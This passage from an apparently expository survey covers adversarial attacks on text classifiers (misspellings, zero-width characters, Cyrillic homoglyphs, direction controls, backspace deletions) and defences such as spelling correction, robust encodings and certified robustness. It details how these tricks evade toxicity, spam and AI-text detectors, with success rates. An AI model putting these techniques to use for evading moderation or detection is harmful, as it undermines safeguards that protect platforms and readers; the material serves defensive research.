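One way to reduce these options is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier, as Lee and Ng had done for spam. Pruthi and colleagues used a neural network that reads a whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. Swapping inner letters therefore has no effect, since "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give the network the same input. To teach it to correct other edits, the team corrupted words in ordinary reviews and trained it to restore the originals. This training needs no sentiment labels, and the same network can serve several classifiers.

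The recognizer knew 10,000 words, and for others it returned "unknown". This happened often enough to matter, because about 5% of the words in the test reviews had never appeared in the training reviews. The team compared three fallbacks:

- **Pass the word through** to the classifier as it is, including any misspelling.
- **Ask a second recognizer** with a larger vocabulary, in this case 78,000 words from a bigger set of film reviews.
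- **Substitute a neutral word**, "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.

Suppose the recognizer restores "mvoie" and "moive" to "movie", accepts "move" as a real word, and does not recognize "mvie" or "moie". If it passes the two unrecognized words through unchanged, BERT receives four distinct inputs ("movie", "move", "mvie" and "moie"), and the sensitivity is 0.8. If it replaces both with "a", BERT receives three, and the sensitivity is 0.6. If it uses a second recognizer, two correct guesses would lower the sensitivity to 0.4, and two different wrong ones would leave it at 0.8.

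The next table compares these fallbacks with After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker, and with adversarial training. Sensitivity is in percent, and the error rate is the share of all words that were still wrong after correction.

| Defence for BERT | Word error rate | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
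| Adversarial training | – | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spell checker | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, pass through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, second recognizer | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training barely helped BERT against attacks with one edit and made it more vulnerable to attacks with two. BERT learned the attacked examples it was trained on, but this did not help it with misspellings of new words in the test reviews.

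Replacing unrecognized words with a neutral word gave the best protection, even though it left about 50% more words wrong than the second recognizer did. Each replacement loses the original word, which counts as an error, but every unrecognized misspelling gets the same replacement, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another. The second recognizer is right more often, but an attacker can look for the misspelling that produces its most damaging mistake.

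The gap between the two was small for BERT, at 2 points with one edit and half a point with two. It was 3.6 points for the whole-word model, where the second recognizer reached only 59.6%, hardly better than no defence. Sensitivity may not fully explain the gap. When the second recognizer guesses wrong, it outputs a real word that may carry the opposite sentiment, while "a" carries almost none.

In the sentence-pair task, replacing unknown words with a neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered pairs from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recognizer did not know some correctly spelled names and replaced them. Passing unknown words through unchanged did not lower accuracy on unaltered pairs, and accuracy was still 84.5% after one edit. A spam filter would face the same choice with the names of people, firms and products.

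Spelling correction remains imperfect. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a repair method for current language models that first looks for suspicious words. One warning sign is fragmentation, where the tokenizer cuts a word into unusually many pieces for its length. Fragmentation alone identified misspelled words with an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.75, and also considering how rare and improbable each word was raised the score to 0.77 to 0.81. The method then replaced each suspicious word with the most common dictionary word within two edits, which restored 67.0% of the words that really were misspelled. These were random typing errors, so the rate for deliberately chosen misspellings may be lower.

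### One code for a word and all its typos

Pruthi and colleagues tested their recognizer against one or two edits per review. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) let the attacker make one edit inside every word, which gives even the four words "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions. Under this attack, BERT's accuracy on movie reviews fell to 53.2% with the neutral-word recognizer preprocessing its input. The attack used a quick search that tried only a tiny fraction of the versions, so the worst-case accuracy was probably much lower.

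Their own defence, robust encodings, groups similar words in advance and gives each group one code, so it doesn't have to guess the intended word. Any typo of a word in the group should receive the same code, and the classifier receives only these codes. If every possible typo in a sentence leads to the same codes, no typo can change the classifier's prediction.

Assigning codes is difficult because words share typos. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or of "aunt". If these two words have different codes, "aut" can match only one of them, and an attacker can change the other word's code by misspelling it as "aut". Giving both words the same code prevents this, but "at" also shares the typo "aet" with "abet", which shares typos with "about". If all words linked this way had the same code, the classifier could no longer tell them apart.

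Jones and colleagues therefore balanced two aims. Stability means that the typos of a word lead to few different codes, and fidelity means that common words keep codes of their own. For a grouping C they defined

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|,

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and B(w) is the set of codes that its typos can receive. A matching formula, Fid(C), penalizes groups that contain several common words. Their program started with 100,000 separate words and merged groups as long as this improved 0.3 × Fid + 0.7 × Stab. In the small example, the balanced grouping keeps "at" and "about" apart and accepts that typos of the rare word "abet" can receive more than one code. A typo with several possible origins gets the code of the most common one, so "aet" counts as "at".

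BERT cannot process arbitrary codes without being retrained from scratch, so each group's code is its most common word. If "at" and "aunt" share a group, BERT receives "at" for both.

With so few codes, a program can check every possible input. If nine words in a ten-word sentence have one possible code each and the tenth has two, all the misspelled versions of the sentence reduce to two inputs. Running the classifier on both shows whether any combination of typos can change its prediction. Only one input was possible for 66% of the movie reviews.

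Across six language tasks, BERT with these codes classified an average of 71.3% of examples correctly under every permitted combination of typos. Against the limited search, BERT with the word recognizer averaged 35.3% and BERT alone averaged 6.6%. On movie reviews, the guaranteed accuracy with the codes was 80.7%, higher than the 75.0% that Pruthi and colleagues measured against a single edit.

The defence lowered accuracy on correctly spelled text from 86.2% to 76.1% on average. The drop ranged from about 4 points on one of the paraphrase tasks to more than 15 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that depends more on exact wording.

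The guarantee covers only the kinds of typo that the designers allowed for. They kept the first and last letters fixed, so it doesn't cover "slottery". It also doesn't cover "mort gage" or a word with a Cyrillic letter. If a designer allowed for more edits, more words would share typos, and either the groups would have to grow or the attacker would regain some choice.

### Limiting how fast the verdict can change

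A different kind of guarantee covers any edits up to a certain number. Researchers usually count edits by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Lottery" and "slottery" are at distance 1. A certificate with radius r for a text guarantees that every text within distance r of it receives the same verdict. That verdict may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of texts whose verdict is both correct and certified.

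The direct way to obtain a certificate is to test every nearby text. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) did this for short news items, which have up to 85,686 versions within one edit. Checking one item took 15 to 29 seconds for a very small classifier on a data-centre GPU, and checking all versions within two edits took too long to finish.

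Their alternative, called LipsLev, uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let g(S) be the classifier's margin on text S, meaning the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If G is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, then for every other text S′

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × d(S, S′),

where d is the Levenshtein distance. Each edit can reduce the margin by at most G, and the verdict cannot change while the margin is above zero. The certified radius is therefore g(S)/G, rounded down, for the closest rival class. With a margin of 2.7 and a constant of 1, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.7, while a third could push it below zero, so the radius is 2.

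An ordinary classifier's constant is far too large for this to work. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one on movie reviews that reached 87.2% accuracy, but its constant was 129, and they could not certify any of its verdicts. They then divided the output of every layer by that layer's constant, which keeps the constant of the whole network at 1 or below. This let them certify some verdicts but lowered accuracy to 66.6%.

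On AG-News, a collection of news items that the classifier sorts into four topics, the best version had an accuracy of 74.8%. Its certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. The direct search showed that 62.1% of the verdicts were correct and safe against any single edit, so the method failed to certify more than a third of these. On fake news the figures were much higher, at 91.3% and 75.3%, but they come from only 50 articles. Longer texts were generally easier to certify. The method's advantage is speed, since one run of the classifier gives both the verdict and the certificate in about a hundredth of a second or less.

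LipsLev works for simple convolutional networks that read single characters, but it does not cover BERT. The layers of models like BERT have no finite Lipschitz constant. A proof would also need a limit on how much one changed character can alter the tokenizer's output, and nobody had worked out such a limit. LipsLev is the method that *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes for certifying text classifiers.

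### Certificates from random deletion

Randomized deletion avoids both obstacles, because it needs no knowledge of the network or the tokenizer. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method, which its inventors first applied to detecting malicious software. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, adapted it to text with several classes. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word of the message at random with a fixed probability p, such as 90%.
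2. Classify the words that remain.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the most frequent verdict.

To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose that an attacker replaces one word. In a share p of the repetitions, the random deletion removes the replaced word, and what remains is exactly what would have remained of the original message. The attacker can influence only the other repetitions, a share of 1 − p. If the attacker changes r words, all of them disappear with probability pʳ, so the attacker can influence a share of at most 1 − pʳ. In the worst case the leading class loses that whole share of the votes and the runner-up gains it. The verdict is therefore safe as long as

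μ₁ − μ₂ > 2 × (1 − pʳ),

where μ₁ is the leading class's share of the votes and μ₂ the runner-up's. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = log_p(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2), rounded down.

If p = 0.9 and a message receives 95% of the votes for spam and 5% for legitimate, the lead is 0.90. For five edits, the right-hand side of the inequality is 2 × (1 − 0.9⁵) = 0.82, which is less than the lead, so the verdict is safe. For six edits it is 2 × (1 − 0.9⁶) = 0.94, which is more than the lead, so the certified radius is 5. The filter can only estimate the vote shares from a sample, so it uses a cautious estimate of each, and the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

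Huang and colleagues counted edits in whole words separated by spaces. Any change within a word, from one added letter to a complete replacement, counts as one edit, however a tokenizer splits the result. "Slottery" is therefore one edit, while "mort gage" is two because it replaces one word and adds another. Removing all the spaces from a message takes as many edits as the message has words, far more than any of these certificates allow. If a defender counted subword tokens instead, "slottery" could count as two edits, since "slot" replaces "lottery" and "tery" is added.

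The results were best for long texts. On a collection of emails that averaged 228 words, the method lowered the spam filter's accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8%. The median certified radius was 6 words, the most the formula allows at a 90% deletion rate. About 23 words of an average email remain after deletion, which is usually enough to recognize spam. For news items of 38 words, the team had to lower the deletion rate to 80%, and the median radius was 2 words.

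Longer film reviews, from IMDB, also had a median radius of only 2, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. Adding one word, such as "not", can reverse a review's meaning, in which case the classifier should change its verdict. A certificate that covers the addition of any word prevents that change. Huang and colleagues note that spam and fake news depend less on single words, so such guarantees suit them better.

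The method also helped against DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack of Gao and colleagues, which was free to make more edits than the certificates cover. Under this attack, random deletion raised accuracy from 80.2% to 94.3% on the emails and from 30.0% to 49.9% on the film reviews.

A fixed deletion rate suits some messages better than others. At 90%, a text message of 20 words would keep two on average, while an email of 1,000 words would keep 100, more than the classifier probably needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, made the rate depend on the number of words n:

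deletion rate = the larger of p_min and 1 − k/n.

For long messages, this leaves about k words regardless of length. The average certified radius rose by more than 50% across four datasets, including one of spam, and accuracy on unaltered text stayed within 2 points of earlier methods of this kind. Long texts benefited most, while short ones gained little because the rate cannot fall below p_min. Without that minimum, the certified radius for short texts would be zero.

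All these versions used 1,000 runs of the classifier to choose the verdict and another 4,000 to certify it, which is a lot of computation for a filter that handles millions of messages. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) cut the certification step to one run. They compute the full certificate for a few hundred sample texts in advance to set a confidence threshold. For a new message, the program deletes words at random once, classifies what remains, and certifies the verdict if the classifier's confidence is above the threshold. Choosing the verdict still takes extra runs, 50 in their experiments with images.

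They tested this on AG-News, which allows a rough comparison with the other two methods. The table gives certified accuracy by number of edits.

| Method | Unit of an edit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | any change to a character | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% | – | – | – |
| Randomized deletion | any change to a token | 91.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 38.2% | 14.5% |
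| One-run approval | an added token | 92.0% | 66.3% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

The one-run method certifies fewer verdicts, covers only added tokens, and gives a weaker guarantee. The other certificates apply to each message separately, while this one ensures only that, on average, at most 5% of future messages receive approval for a verdict that an attacker has changed. This limit holds only if the messages, before tampering, resemble the samples used to set the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker can't control this, but a spammer chooses what to advertise as well as how to misspell it, and can send one approved message to a million people.

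## Invisible characters against toxicity classifiers

A reader could notice the edits in the earlier cases, such as a wrong letter or a missing space. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) changed how a computer stores a text while leaving its appearance the same, or nearly so. With at most five such changes per sentence, they reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%. They tested 2021 systems, but the same changes can still disrupt a classifier whose developer doesn't clean the text first.

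Scammers had used some of these tricks earlier. In 2018 the developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed what to do about zero-width characters in extortion emails. Late that year the security firm Avanan discovered that phishers were getting past Microsoft Office 365's defences by putting such characters inside malicious links, as *Fall of Giants* (2021) recounts. That study examined only zero-width characters and identified 24 of them. Boucher and colleagues covered a wider range of changes and tested them on more kinds of system.

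### Four ways to hide an edit

Boucher and colleagues sorted the changes into four classes. Each has much the same effect on the tokens as a visible edit, which the harmless word "garden" can illustrate:

| Class | The reader sees | The computer stores | Similar visible edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | garden | "gar", a zero-width space, "den" | a space inside the word |
| Homoglyph | garden | "garden" with a Cyrillic "а" | a replaced letter |
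| Reordering | garden | "gadren" with direction controls | two swapped letters |
| Deletion | garden | "garx", a backspace, "den" | an added letter |

An invisible character between two words leaves both words whole but puts an extra token between them, often the unknown token. Inside a word, it also splits the word into shorter pieces. Boucher and colleagues show the effect on an English-to-French translation program, which translated "And I think about my father" correctly. After they added two invisible characters, one of which split "father" into "fat" and "her", the program translated "fat" as a separate word, and the French sentence was about body fat instead of a father.

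When a homoglyph replaces a letter, the classifier receives a rare token, an unknown token or a few fragments instead of the usual token. Boucher and colleagues replaced the Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic one, and Google Translate turned the name into the Russian word for "father".

Reordering relies on Unicode control characters that set the direction of text. Unicode has them because a document may mix English with Hebrew or Arabic, which run from right to left. Some of these characters override the normal direction, which lets a writer display stored characters in almost any order. In one published example, the computer stores the account number 4321, the screen shows 1234, and a translation program outputs 4321. A tokenizer receives the characters in their stored order, along with the controls, regardless of how they are displayed.

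In a deletion attack, the attacker inserts an extra character followed by a control character such as a backspace. A display program that applies the backspace erases the extra character, so the reader never sees it, but the tokenizer still receives both characters.

These last two classes are harder to clean up than the first. Stripping the zero-width space from the stored "garden" restores the word, but stripping the direction controls leaves "gadren", and stripping the backspace leaves "garxden". *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses a single cleaning rule to remove both zero-width characters and direction marks, because Unicode puts them in the same category of format characters. That rule repairs words split by zero-width characters but leaves reordered letters in the wrong order. To recover the intended word, a program has to apply the direction controls and backspaces before removing them.

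### Eight systems and up to five changes

Boucher and colleagues tested their attacks on five tasks: translation, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and recognizing emotions. They attacked five open-source models and three commercial services (Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Perspective).

These were black-box attacks with no limit on the number of attempts. For each text, an automated search used the model's outputs to choose up to five changes, all of the same class. Boucher and colleagues kept this search short, so a longer search could probably do more damage than they measured. But few real filters would allow unlimited attempts.

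The attack classes differ in how many characters they add per change. One change involves one character for an invisible character or a homoglyph, but a deletion adds two characters and a reordering adds ten control characters to swap a single pair. Five reorderings therefore add 50 characters to the stored text. Comparing the classes at the same number of changes shows how few places an attacker has to alter, but gives little indication of how many extra characters each class puts into the input.

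### IBM's classifier and Perspective

Boucher and colleagues tested IBM's open-source toxicity classifier on 250 sentences from Wikipedia discussions that people had labelled as toxic. They measured the share that the classifier still recognized as toxic after zero to five changes. Invisible characters had no effect, but homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75%, and the damage grew with the number of changes.

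Boucher and colleagues thought the classifier might have learned to handle invisible characters because its training data contained them, but considered it more likely that its tokenizer discarded them. The other results support the second explanation. Invisible characters also had no effect on the models for names and emotions, which were versions of BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. Google's code for BERT's cleaning step treats zero-width characters as control characters and deletes them. It also deletes backspaces and direction controls, but leaves the letters they were meant to erase or reorder, which would explain why deletions and reorderings still worked.

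Developers who chose BERT for its accuracy got this protection incidentally. They could lose it without noticing if they switched to a model with a different cleaning step, because ordinary test data contains few zero-width characters.

In the best-known example from the paper, the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" had a toxicity score of 96.8%. Adding five deletions, each an unwanted letter followed by a backspace, lowered the score to 8.2%. The stored text still contained the five extra letters, so the classifier received several misspelled words. The drop resembles those that Hosseini and colleagues achieved in 2017 with visible misspellings. However, this is a single example, which Boucher and colleagues presumably picked because the change was so large.

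They repeated the test on Perspective with 50 toxic sentences and published the results only as a graph, with no numbers in the text. They reported that all eight systems were vulnerable to at least three of the four classes of attack, and most of them to all four. Three of the eight had resisted invisible characters, so "most" suggests that the other five, including Perspective, were vulnerable to them.

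In *All You Need is "Leet"*, Kahu and Ahuja (2025) tested zero-width spaces against Perspective by inserting them into the most toxic word of each tweet in a collection of about 20,000. Afterwards, 46.9% of the tweets had moved out of the toxic range, which they defined as scores above 66%. Some of these scores may have fallen only slightly, since a drop from 67% to 65% would count. They posted the paper in 2025, but its references date from 2019 and earlier, and the system they describe is an old version of Perspective that worked with whole words.

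One zero-width space was not enough in their test, and the altered tweets differed from the originals by 35 characters on average. Swapping two letters in the most toxic words moved 31.2% of the tweets out of the toxic range, and removing all the spaces moved 79.8%. The invisible attack did better than swapping letters but much worse than removing the spaces, although any reader would notice missing spaces and the invisible attack leaves the tweet looking normal.

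### Entailment, emotions and translation

The entailment model was a version of RoBERTa that labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In one example, it assigned a 99.8% probability that "Oh, what a fool I feel!" contradicts "I am beyond proud." Inserting five zero-width spaces into the first sentence reduced that probability to 0.3%. Across 500 sentence pairs, one change lowered the accuracy considerably.

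Boucher and colleagues also tried to force a particular label. They took 100 pairs, aimed for each of the three labels in turn, and succeeded in up to 80.0% of attempts with five changes. This somewhat overstates the attack's success, because a third of the attempts aimed for the label the model would have given without any changes. Excluding those, the attack succeeded about 70% of the time.

In a second version of this test, the attacker saw only the label the model chose, not the probabilities. The success rate hardly changed, at 79.6%. Real filters rarely show their probabilities. Hiding them gives the attacker less information per attempt, but this result suggests that it offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying.

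The emotion classifier sorted short texts into six classes, and attacks aimed at a particular class succeeded up to 79.2% of the time. One attempt in six needed no change, so the success rate for the rest was about 75%. Attacks on the name-finding model had a higher success rate, 90.2%, but that test was easier to pass because only one token in the text had to receive the target label.

A few changes can have this much effect because the attacker can put them where they matter. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same kind of attack on a BERT classifier that checks claims against evidence, and found that the attack often altered names and main verbs, the words a claim depends on. The tokenizer turned the altered words into unknown tokens or wrong subwords.

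Boucher and colleagues compared their four classes of hidden attack with five visible attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextBugger, on the entailment model. With ten changes per text, the hidden attacks were about as effective as the visible ones.

The changes also lowered the quality of translations. Texts altered to cause errors in Google's translator tended to cause errors in Microsoft's too, so an attacker could prepare them on one service and use them on another. Other altered texts made the open-source translation model take at least twice as long to process a sentence, and reorderings were among the most effective changes. Sending many such texts could slow down a service without changing any classification.

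### Where the changes stay hidden

Boucher and colleagues call a change imperceptible if an average reader would miss it in a common font, even if it leaves a small visible difference. They judged visibility by Unifont, a free font that covers most of Unicode, rather than by asking readers. Whether a change stays hidden depends on the font, the program that displays the text and how the text reaches that program.

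Some Unicode characters are meant to be invisible, but a font can still give them a visible shape. A character that is merely missing from a font is no use to an attacker, because most programs display a box or a question mark in its place. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 code points in Unicode's control and format categories by displaying each in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Only 130 stayed invisible without disturbing the layout, and some of those may show up in other browsers or editors. Homoglyphs also depend on the font. Two letters that look identical in one typeface may differ slightly in another, and a reader who sees them side by side may notice.

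Reordering doesn't depend on the font, because the display program decides the order of the characters. Boucher and colleagues tested their method in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and expected most mature programs to behave similarly. Some programs handle particular combinations of direction controls differently and show the reader jumbled letters.

Invisible characters and homoglyphs survive copying, so they spread easily when people share a post. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), describes a person who copies a disguised drug name from a social media post into a search engine. The copy keeps the hidden changes, which retyping the name would remove. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that these characters can also survive delivery by text message.

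An attacker who uses deletions usually needs direct access to the input. Most programs don't copy erased characters to the clipboard, so a person who copies the displayed text gets only the visible characters. The attacker has to send the stored text, including the backspaces, straight to the classifier or to a site that accepts posts from programs. The site also has to apply the backspaces when it displays the text. The 2021 paper describes deletions as generally independent of the platform, but the researchers' website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, says they display as intended only in some settings, such as text printed by a Python program.

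This weakens the example with the 8.2% score. On a page that ignores backspaces, readers would see the five extra letters, and the attack would be an ordinary misspelling. Invisible characters and homoglyphs are the more practical threat to a public comment section. IBM's classifier resisted invisible characters but not homoglyphs.

### What changed after disclosure

Boucher and colleagues told the affected companies about the weaknesses and suggested defences, such as cleaning the text or using optical character recognition to read it from an image. More than two years later, Boucher's thesis reports "virtually no changes". The exception was Google Translate, which had become robust to homoglyphs and invisible characters but remained vulnerable to direction controls. This fits how these attacks differ, since stripping or replacing single characters cannot restore the order of the letters.

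Google also switched Perspective to the byte-level model of Lees and colleagues in 2022, but Boucher does not list this as a response to the disclosure.

The makers of programming tools reacted very differently when Boucher and a colleague showed that direction controls could make source code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer ran something else. A 99-day disclosure period led to patches for dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories. To explain the contrast, Boucher suggests that security teams and language-model teams may each expect the other to fix such a problem, that people who build operating systems are more used to shipping urgent patches, and that retraining a large model takes time and money. The last reason is the weakest, because a developer can clean text before it reaches the tokenizer without retraining the model.

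Perspective will close at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering its users direct help with moving to another classifier. Users who switch can't assume that the new classifier handles hidden characters the way Perspective did.

### Tests of newer classifiers

Many moderators now use large language models, which classify a comment by following instructions instead of being trained for that one task. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that many models still performed notably well on text with several times as many invisible characters as visible ones. The paper attributes this to a high tolerance for words that the tokenizer has cut into odd fragments. This doesn't contradict the results of Boucher and colleagues, who chose each character's position to do damage, whereas Zhuo, Ning and colleagues inserted the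 characters as random noise.

Smaller detectors can still fail almost completely. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) added zero-width characters to texts and tested detectors of AI-written text on them. One detector, which relies on how probable a language model finds each word, wrongly labeled 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written when they contained these characters. After a cleaning step, the rate was 1.0%. The hidden characters caused false positives, not evasion, so a person could be wrongly flagged for text that picked up stray characters when copied from elsewhere.

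The broadest recent test of moderation, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concerns lookalike writing in Chinese. It tested twelve language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on harmful and harmless texts with some characters altered. The alterations split characters into their visible parts or replaced those parts with similar shapes from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") can become 力口, its two components, or カロ, two Japanese letters that look much the same. Unlike a zero-width space, these changes are visible, but two annotators who saw each altered character without context still identified the original 99.13% of the time.

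Wang and colleagues compared the models' classifications on 176,916 pairs of original and altered inputs, some as text and some as images. With the altered inputs, the share of harmful content the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless content they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Altering the words that make a text harmful reduced performance more than altering the words around them, and altering both reduced it the most. With text input, characters from other scripts were especially difficult for the models.

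An average increase of 6.1 points is far smaller than the losses of 2021, but the tests differ in ways that favour the newer models. Wang and colleagues applied their changes by fixed rules and did not search for the version that would fool a particular model. The verdicts were also less stable than the average suggests. Only 75.7% of the verdicts that were correct on the original text stayed correct after the change, yet overall accuracy fell by just 5.0 points, so many other verdicts must have changed from wrong to right. Some of this instability may reflect unclear cases, since the human annotators often disagreed on the labels before reconciling them.

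Developers can test their own classifiers with public tools. Boucher and colleagues released their experiment's code and all the altered texts, and their website has a page that checks a text for hidden changes. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* reuses their code to test spam filters with invisible characters and homoglyphs. *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art* (2024), a benchmark of words drawn as pictures made of characters, includes a homoglyph attack for comparison. Wang and colleagues published their Chinese test set. The 2025 and 2026 tests described here don't include reorderings or deletions, so a developer who relies on those tests alone would not learn whether a classifier handles these attacks.

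## Lookalike letters against detectors of AI-written text

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different code points. Latin and Cyrillic share some letter shapes because both took letters from Greek, but Unicode encodes each script separately. Eleven lower-case Cyrillic letters are identical or nearly identical to Latin ones, so they can be used to imitate a web address. In 2001 Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher demonstrated this by registering a version of microsoft.com that contained Cyrillic letters. Many domain registries and browsers now restrict names that mix alphabets. Detectors of AI-written text often have no such restriction, and a few lookalike letters can make them classify AI-written text as human.

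### From one letter to most of the tokens

Many of these detectors are versions of RoBERTa, which has a byte-level BPE tokenizer. Changing the "a" in "garden" to a Cyrillic "а" therefore replaces one common token with at least three: the bytes of the Cyrillic letter and a fragment of the word on each side.

In one example from *SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024), replacing 10% of the characters with lookalikes changed 70% of the tokenization. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If each letter has a 10% chance of replacement, about four in ten five-letter words contain at least one lookalike. Suppose those four words each become three or four tokens, while the other six stay whole. Then 12 to 16 of the resulting 18 to 22 tokens are new, or roughly 70%.

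### Models and human readers

In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) compared how people and language software cope with lookalike characters. Their program, VIPER, gives each character a fixed probability of being replaced with one of up to 20 similar ones. An easy version only adds an accent mark to each letter it changes. Harder versions choose characters with related Unicode names or similar images.

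Six people tried to type out the original sentences. Even when VIPER had replaced 80% of the characters, they restored at least 93% of the text on average. They got 75% of the sentences exactly right with the easy version of VIPER and 72.5% with unaltered sentences, where they also made copying mistakes.

The models did much worse. With 10% of characters replaced, a program that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its performance. With 40% replaced, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on scored below 60% of their usual level. The toxic-comment classifier lost the least, 30% with 90% replaced. But that task was scored by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, so a classifier that starts near 1 and loses 30% has lost more than half its advantage over guessing.

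The easy and harder versions lowered the models' performance by about the same amount, although people found the easy one much easier. Most of the team's own models read single characters instead of subwords, so the losses do not come from re-segmentation. These models learned a vector for each character from the text around it, and the vectors held almost no information about the characters' shapes. The nearest neighbours of "i", for example, were almost all unrelated Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

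Eger and colleagues therefore tried visual character vectors. They drew each character on a 24-by-24 pixel grid and used the 576 brightness values as its vector, so characters with the same shape have the same vector. This considerably improved the pronunciation program but slightly lowered performance on the two word-labelling tasks. The vectors worked better when combined with adversarial training. With half the characters replaced, the combination raised part-of-speech labelling performance by about 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for adversarial training alone.

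A simple rule that replaced each unusual character with the most similar ordinary one almost completely undid the easy version of the attack. The combined defence did better against harder replacements, except on toxic comments. None of the defences restored normal performance at high replacement rates. A developer can't simply add visual vectors to RoBERTa, because its vectors represent tokens, not characters.

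### The first detector tests and a plateau in 2026

In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, Wolff and Wolff (2020) tested a RoBERTa detector that OpenAI had trained to recognize GPT-2's output. It detected 97.44% of 5,000 GPT-2 texts. When Wolff and Wolff changed 1.5% of the characters by replacing some of the letters "a" and "e" with Cyrillic lookalikes, it detected 13.57%. When they replaced every "a" and "e", it detected 0.26%. Using common misspellings in 5% of the words, with no Cyrillic letters, lowered the detection rate to 22.68%.

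At the same 1.5% rate, replacing only "c" or only "p" was less effective. The detector still recognized 36.94% of the texts with "c" replaced and 42.25% with "p" replaced. Wolff and Wolff don't explain the difference. A possible reason is that "a" and "e" appear in many of the most frequent English words, such as "the" and "and", whose patterns the detector had learned best.

Wolff and Wolff also measured how well a small version of GPT-2 could predict each text. The actual next word ranked 14th on average among its predictions for machine-written text, 128th for human text and 371st for machine-written text with homoglyphs. The detector classified the altered text as human, even though it was less predictable than human writing and people don't normally mix two alphabets in English. They concluded that the detector had learned only what is typical of machine text and treated everything else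 as human.

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 with a RoBERTa detector trained on a different collection of texts. The detector scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and a text evades it by scoring below 0.5.

| Characters replaced | Average replacements per text | Texts that evaded the detector | Average score |
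|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Creanga and Dinu attribute the evasion to rare or unknown tokens. Rare tokens are the more likely cause, because RoBERTa's tokenizer can represent any character as bytes. Creanga and Dinu don't explain why evasion stops rising at 41%, but their figures narrow down the possible explanations.

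The attack had not run out of letters to replace, since the number of replacements kept growing. The texts that were still caught were not close to evading detection either. At 20%, the detector still caught 59% of the texts and the average score was 0.590, as expected if nearly every text scored close to 0 or 1. Further replacements apparently did not lower the high scores.

One possible reason is that homoglyphs have already broken most of the useful words by then. At a 20% rate, about two thirds of five-letter words contain a foreign letter. The detector may classify the remaining texts from features that homoglyphs leave intact, such as punctuation or length. Alternatively, it may tend to label unfamiliar text as machine-written. It already leaned that way at its normal threshold, where it wrongly flagged 76.3% of formal human texts. Putting the same homoglyphs into human texts would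 help decide between these explanations. If the detector flagged most of those too, the 59% would suggest bias rather than successful detection.

### Trained and statistical detectors

RoBERTa detectors learn from labelled examples. Statistical detectors instead use a general language model to measure how predictable a text is, often by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ)),

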